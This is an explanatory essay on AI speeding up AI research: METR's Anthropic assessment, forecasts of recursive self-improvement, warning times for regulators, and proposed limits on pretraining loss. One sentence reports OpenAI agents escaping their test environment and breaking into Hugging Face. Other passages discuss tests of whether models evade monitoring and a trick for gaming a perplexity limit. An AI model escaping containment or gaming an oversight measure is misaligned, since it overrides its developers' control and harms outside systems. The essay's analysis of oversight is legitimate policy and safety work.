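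METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change. METR was less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably mattered more.

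Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous, and METR reports that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it. The scores mostly measure tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate the gain in messier work. Chan and Huamani (2026) also report, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. A company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to make fast progress, though Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down.

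Even with these doubts, the result is the best available evidence that the loop has started. It also surprised people who follow the subject closely. In the spring, Todd had calculated that AI was probably not helping researchers enough to explain Claude Mythos Preview's leap in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

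According to Mowshowitz, people outside Anthropic who looked only at its released models could conclude that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress had not changed afterward. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much less plausible. A speedup inside a company can therefore continue for months before public charts show it clearly.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company will consider the threshold met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold "imminently". Cotra thinks it had already met it by then, though she did not work on her colleagues' assessment or see the evidence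 that Anthropic removed.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this view on November 5, almost four months later.

### Why twice the progress may need ten times the labor

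If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it is probably speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra calculates this using effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one without new algorithms. For example, if the newer model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

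If computing power and algorithms each supplied half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. She assumes that labor and experiments matter equally:

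progress in algorithms = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, doubling the pace of this progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times. The labor needed then keeps rising, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months of faster progress, AI must now be multiplying the researchers' labor by about ten.

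She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticized the company in May for relying on a staff survey to argue that the risk was low. The sample was small, and earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it, which Anthropic's argument did not account for.

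### Could experiments or computing power limit the loop?

In Cotra's formula, a shortage of computers for experiments weakens the loop without stopping it. With the same computers, 100 times as much labor makes algorithms improve ten times as fast. But the shortage can keep progress from accelerating. In the earlier example, each doubling of AI ability made research twice as fast, and the next doubling needed 1.5 times as much research. If each doubling of ability doubles only the labor, research becomes just 1.41 times as fast, and each doubling takes 6% longer than the last. If the company also adds 30% more computing power for experiments with each doubling, each one takes 7% less time than the last, and progress accelerates.

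Under other assumptions, the speedup has a hard limit. Suppose 30% of the time in every research project goes to waiting for experiments to finish, and AI can't shorten the wait. Multiplying labor by ten then makes research 2.7 times as fast, and even unlimited labor makes it only 3.3 times as fast. Choosing experiments better or testing on smaller models could raise the limit, but a company still has to train the final model.

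Progress is also limited because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Cotra explains that the number of human researchers is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to add more and more labor just to keep progress at its new speed. If AI's help stopped growing, progress would slow toward the old rate. The current factor of two therefore doesn't show that the loop will sustain itself.

Human judgment could also limit how much AI speeds up research. Epoch AI tested recent models on its own research tasks, and none met its standard for employees. If people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, they may delay the rest of the work, just as experiments would. In 2021 Christiano accepted that such bottlenecks count. By his definition, AI makes research twice as fast only if the whole field achieves twice as much, including the parts where people have to wait for each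 other.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding is significant because METR had seen Anthropic's data on computing power and research. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence is. A year is also a short time. Labor and software can grow quickly in a year, but companies need longer to build chip plants and power stations.

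### Forecasts since the assessment

If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next two years will bring as much progress as four years at the old rate. If it rises to four times the old rate in the first year and eight times in the second, they will bring as much as twelve. The data since October 2025 can't show which is more likely, because they establish one rise in speed and give little evidence about the next.

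Most published forecasts assume the acceleration will compound. Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she presents it as a naive calculation, not her own forecast. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

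These dates are close to those in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and is far beyond human ability by the end of the year. Mowshowitz judges that the speedup METR measured is several months ahead of the scenario. Cotra writes that, taken naively, METR's result points to earlier dates than most outside researchers, including the AI Futures Project, have projected.

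The forecasts all rely heavily on data from one company, so they are not independent. They also extend a short trend through the point where experiments and human judgment are most likely to start limiting progress. The dates are best read as estimates that assume nothing slows the trend.

The evidence so far supports Christiano's view of the technology. AI that is only moderately good at speeding up its own development has come first, and people have measured it. His prediction about the economy is more doubtful. In 2021 he suggested that after AI first made the whole field twice as fast, it might take six months to double the speed again and then three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into about a year, which is too short for world output to complete a four-year doubling first.

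## How much time would a warning leave, and could it be used?

At the recent pace of AI progress, an ability well beyond today's models may be only about a year away. A year is plenty of time to fix software, but passing a law usually takes longer. AI companies also see what their strongest models can do months before anyone else does, so everyone else gets less warning.

### Fourteen months or seven

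Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some way once it can complete tasks 16 times as long as it can now. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised estimates, the length of tasks that recent models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if that trend continued, AI would reach the dangerous level in about 14 months.

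If a company then produces a model seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview was at hacking, the ability arrives after 7.4 months instead. Whether people are ready depends on this sum:

time to spare = doublings needed × doubling time − size of jump − time to accept the evidence − time to prepare

| Time to accept the evidence and prepare | Steady trend | Trend with a seven-month jump |
|---|---|---|
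| 6 months | 8.4 months to spare | 1.4 months to spare |
| 12 months | 2.4 months to spare | 4.6 months late |
| 24 months | 9.6 months late | 16.6 months late |

The jump changes the outcome only for preparations that take between 7.4 and 14.4 months in total. With or without the jump, shorter preparations would be finished in time and longer ones would be late.

AI Impacts ignored jumps worth less than ten years of progress. That was sensible for ships and bridges, whose records rose so slowly that a few months of progress made no difference. But when task length grows tenfold a year, a jump worth seven months of progress removes half the warning, even though the model handles tasks only about four times as long as expected.

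Mythos Preview had a lead in general ability as well as in hacking. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the size of its jump on Anthropic's index of general ability in two ways. Reading the scores off Anthropic's chart gives about six months of progress in two months, a lead of four months. Anthropic's own estimate of the change in slope gives more than eight months of progress in the same two months, a lead of more than six.

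Using an outdated growth rate can shorten the warning even more than a jump does. A forecaster who relied on METR's original doubling time of 207 days would expect the ability in 27 months, almost 13 months too late.

Slow preparations have to begin while the danger still looks remote. If the length of tasks AI can do grows tenfold a year, it grows a hundredfold in two years. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Preparations that take two years would then have to begin when AI can do tasks of about an hour and 40 minutes. By METR's estimate, o3 was past that point in April 2025, when few governments would have acted on a chart of software tasks.

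### How quickly institutions have responded

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that deadline postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Companies with systems in the first group gained 16 months, which is longer than the whole warning in the example.

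The amendment, which gave companies more time, went from proposal to law in about eight months, so the EU can legislate quickly when a deadline is close.

Much could change before the second group of EU duties begins. In June, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, five months before those duties start. Even then, the duties would not cover research inside a company.

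International rules take longer still. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the rules and that governments have not decided whether to make them legally binding. If they choose a treaty, countries will also need time to ratify it.

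Software developers can respond within days. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and some organizations, including the BBC, temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation.

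PHP's developers could move this fast because they already had the authority to publish a fix, website owners already knew how to install one, and nobody needed persuading that the flaws existed. To pass a law, people must first agree that there is a problem and then agree on who should bear the burden of solving it.

AI companies can also act quickly, at least after an alarming incident. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on frontier models as a result. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of a more general worry about AI improving itself. Even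 if a six-week delay held back all AI progress, it would add only about a tenth to the warning time in the example, and one company's delay would not slow its rivals.

### Who sees the evidence

In early December 2026, Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Outsiders learned of the August model about four months late, slightly longer than one doubling takes at the rate in the example.

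OpenAI's data show a longer delay. The company has privately tracked how well its models predict text since at least 2019, and published the figures from GPT-3.5 onward on November 22, 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' prediction error had been falling about seven times as fast since February as from 2022 to 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as the first information from a closed lab to confirm that pretraining was still improving. The public evidence came nine months after the change. At tenfold growth a year, task length increases more than fivefold in that time.

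A careful outsider might have guessed some of this. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI was widely known to have struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, the change was mostly OpenAI catching up, so the new pace might not last. The chart by Cotra and colleagues fits this explanation and a lasting acceleration equally well.

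Outsiders can also watch indirect signs. Todd suggests the price of renting computing power, which should rise if better algorithms increase the value of each chip faster than companies can build new ones. But prices also respond to investment and shortages, so a rise is weak evidence about any particular AI ability.

Outside assessors can close part of the gap. METR's work inside Anthropic gave the public its first good estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Apollo Research, which also studies AI behavior, has announced a pilot with OpenAI intended to lead to evaluations by embedded staff. But assessors add credibility more reliably than they add speed. For example, METR's view of Anthropic's July models took almost four months to become public.

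The law can require companies to report risks instead of relying on their goodwill. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This gives at least one government, though not the public, regular information about the risks of unreleased models.

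The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a definition that may already be out of date. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Lawmakers used computing power as a smooth, measurable stand-in for ability, but more efficient training weakened the link between the two.

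### Can a smooth measure serve as an alarm?

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that really came next. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity:

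perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better predictions. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99, measured on OpenAI code that the company kept out of training. At that loss, a model typically assigns the correct fragment a probability of 37%. Models began solving open mathematics problems at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

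Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies use this measure, along with others, to set common limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

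Loss is useful as a warning sign because developers can measure it before the later stages of training, and because it still distinguishes models that have reached the top of most benchmarks. Pachocki also made a testable prediction that the next group of abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that these could include breakthroughs in the algorithms used to train AI, perhaps as early as 2027.

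How much warning this gives depends almost entirely on which trend continues. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the rate Cotra and colleagues found for 2022 to 2025, but less than five months at the rate since February 2026.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit. His main evidence came from OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

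| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, or about 19 months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone relying on loss for warning would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

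In 2026, by contrast, loss began falling seven times as fast, while the best public scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to their existing trend. The two measures changed pace more than a year apart, so an alarm based on only one of them would have missed the change in the other.

Kaplan also worried that companies could respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous, or by using the waiting time to find better training methods. Comparing companies is difficult too, because each measures loss on its own code.

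Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, he found that ability among models with the same perplexity still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall (95% interval 35 to 75%). If this also holds for closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. In the example, 14.4 months would become about 28 (range 19 to 41), enough time for some of the preparations that take two years. But Ivanov doubted that the result would transfer neatly, and companies under a limit would have more reason to improve everything except pretraining.

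The AI Futures Project supported the proposal despite finding further problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. Outside auditors would have to look for subtler versions of this trick. The researchers thought a third party could fairly easily create a shared test to compare companies.

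They were more concerned about unused progress. If companies keep finding better algorithms while a limit holds, whoever breaks it can catch up very quickly. A limit can therefore turn a steady trend into a jump and leave everyone else with less warning than before.

Kaplan suggested replacing the single limit with three measures: a score for the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Assessors working inside the companies would verify all three. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately proposed that after training a model that advances the frontier, companies wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. A waiting period would create warning time without anyone having to predict what the model will do, but it would help outsiders only if they could examine the model during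 those days.

### Slow adoption as a source of warning

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society has more time than AI systems' test scores suggest, because a new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions change slowly however good the technology is.

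Their best-known comparison is with electricity in factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s. Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains in productivity came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. It took until the 1920s for electricity to supply just over half of the mechanical power in American factories.

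If AI follows this path, even a sudden jump in ability would leave years to write rules and retrain workers. In their plan for OpenAI, Altman and Pachocki similarly compare AI to electricity, which did not change every household overnight, and to cars, which became broadly beneficial only once societies had added seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests. But they also expect AI that does AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years, and only a handful of companies would need to adopt it for that to happen.

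The argument is strong for harms that depend on widespread use, such as the loss of jobs across an industry. These would be visible in adoption figures as they developed, and employers take time to reorganize. The argument is much weaker for harms that one group can cause alone. An attacker with a capable model can exploit software that millions of people installed years ago. The atomic bomb likewise didn't need widespread adoption to cause harm.

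Slow adoption can even shorten the useful warning, because defenses have to spread too. After PHP's developers released their fixes, every website owner still had to install them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient and expect AI to help defenders as well as attackers. They may be right in the long run, but a hospital that takes a year to update its equipment may face attackers who adopt new tools sooner.

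### Trends that nobody was watching

OpenAI's chart of falling loss looks like a clear warning in hindsight, because the company has labeled it with the abilities that appeared along the way. Yudkowsky responded, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Even someone who had correctly forecast a loss of 0.76 would not have known that a model at that level could solve open mathematics problems.

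This objection is hard to answer with evidence gathered afterward. Researchers can choose among dozens of measures, and at least one will probably have risen smoothly before any given breakthrough. A fairer test is whether somebody published the trend and said what it implied before the event. The hacking trend passes this test, since Peters published a doubling time ten months before Mythos Preview, but the link between loss and mathematics fails it. Pachocki's forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 will be a proper test because he made it in advance, although people could disagree about whether the "breakthroughs in algorithms" he predicted had happened.

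A published trend is no warning to people who never see it. In June 2025 a water company's managers had no reason to read a blog about benchmarks of AI hacking ability, and they could not have known which of many AI forecasts to believe. Their warning began when a supplier or a government told them to act.

Some companies have tried to decide in advance what counts as a warning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name the abilities that would be intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards. One such ability is helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. To test for it, assessors can have novices attempt a simulated version of the steps and compare the success rates of those with and without access to the model.

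Such tests reassure people only while models fail them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that developers could once cite low scores as evidence that their models were below a dangerous level, but that by early 2026 the models were passing too many of the tests for this to work. A company may then be unable to tell whether its next model is just short of a threshold or far past it. It could carry on if its rules require action only after proof of danger, but if they require proof of safety, it would have to stop until somebody builds a harder test.
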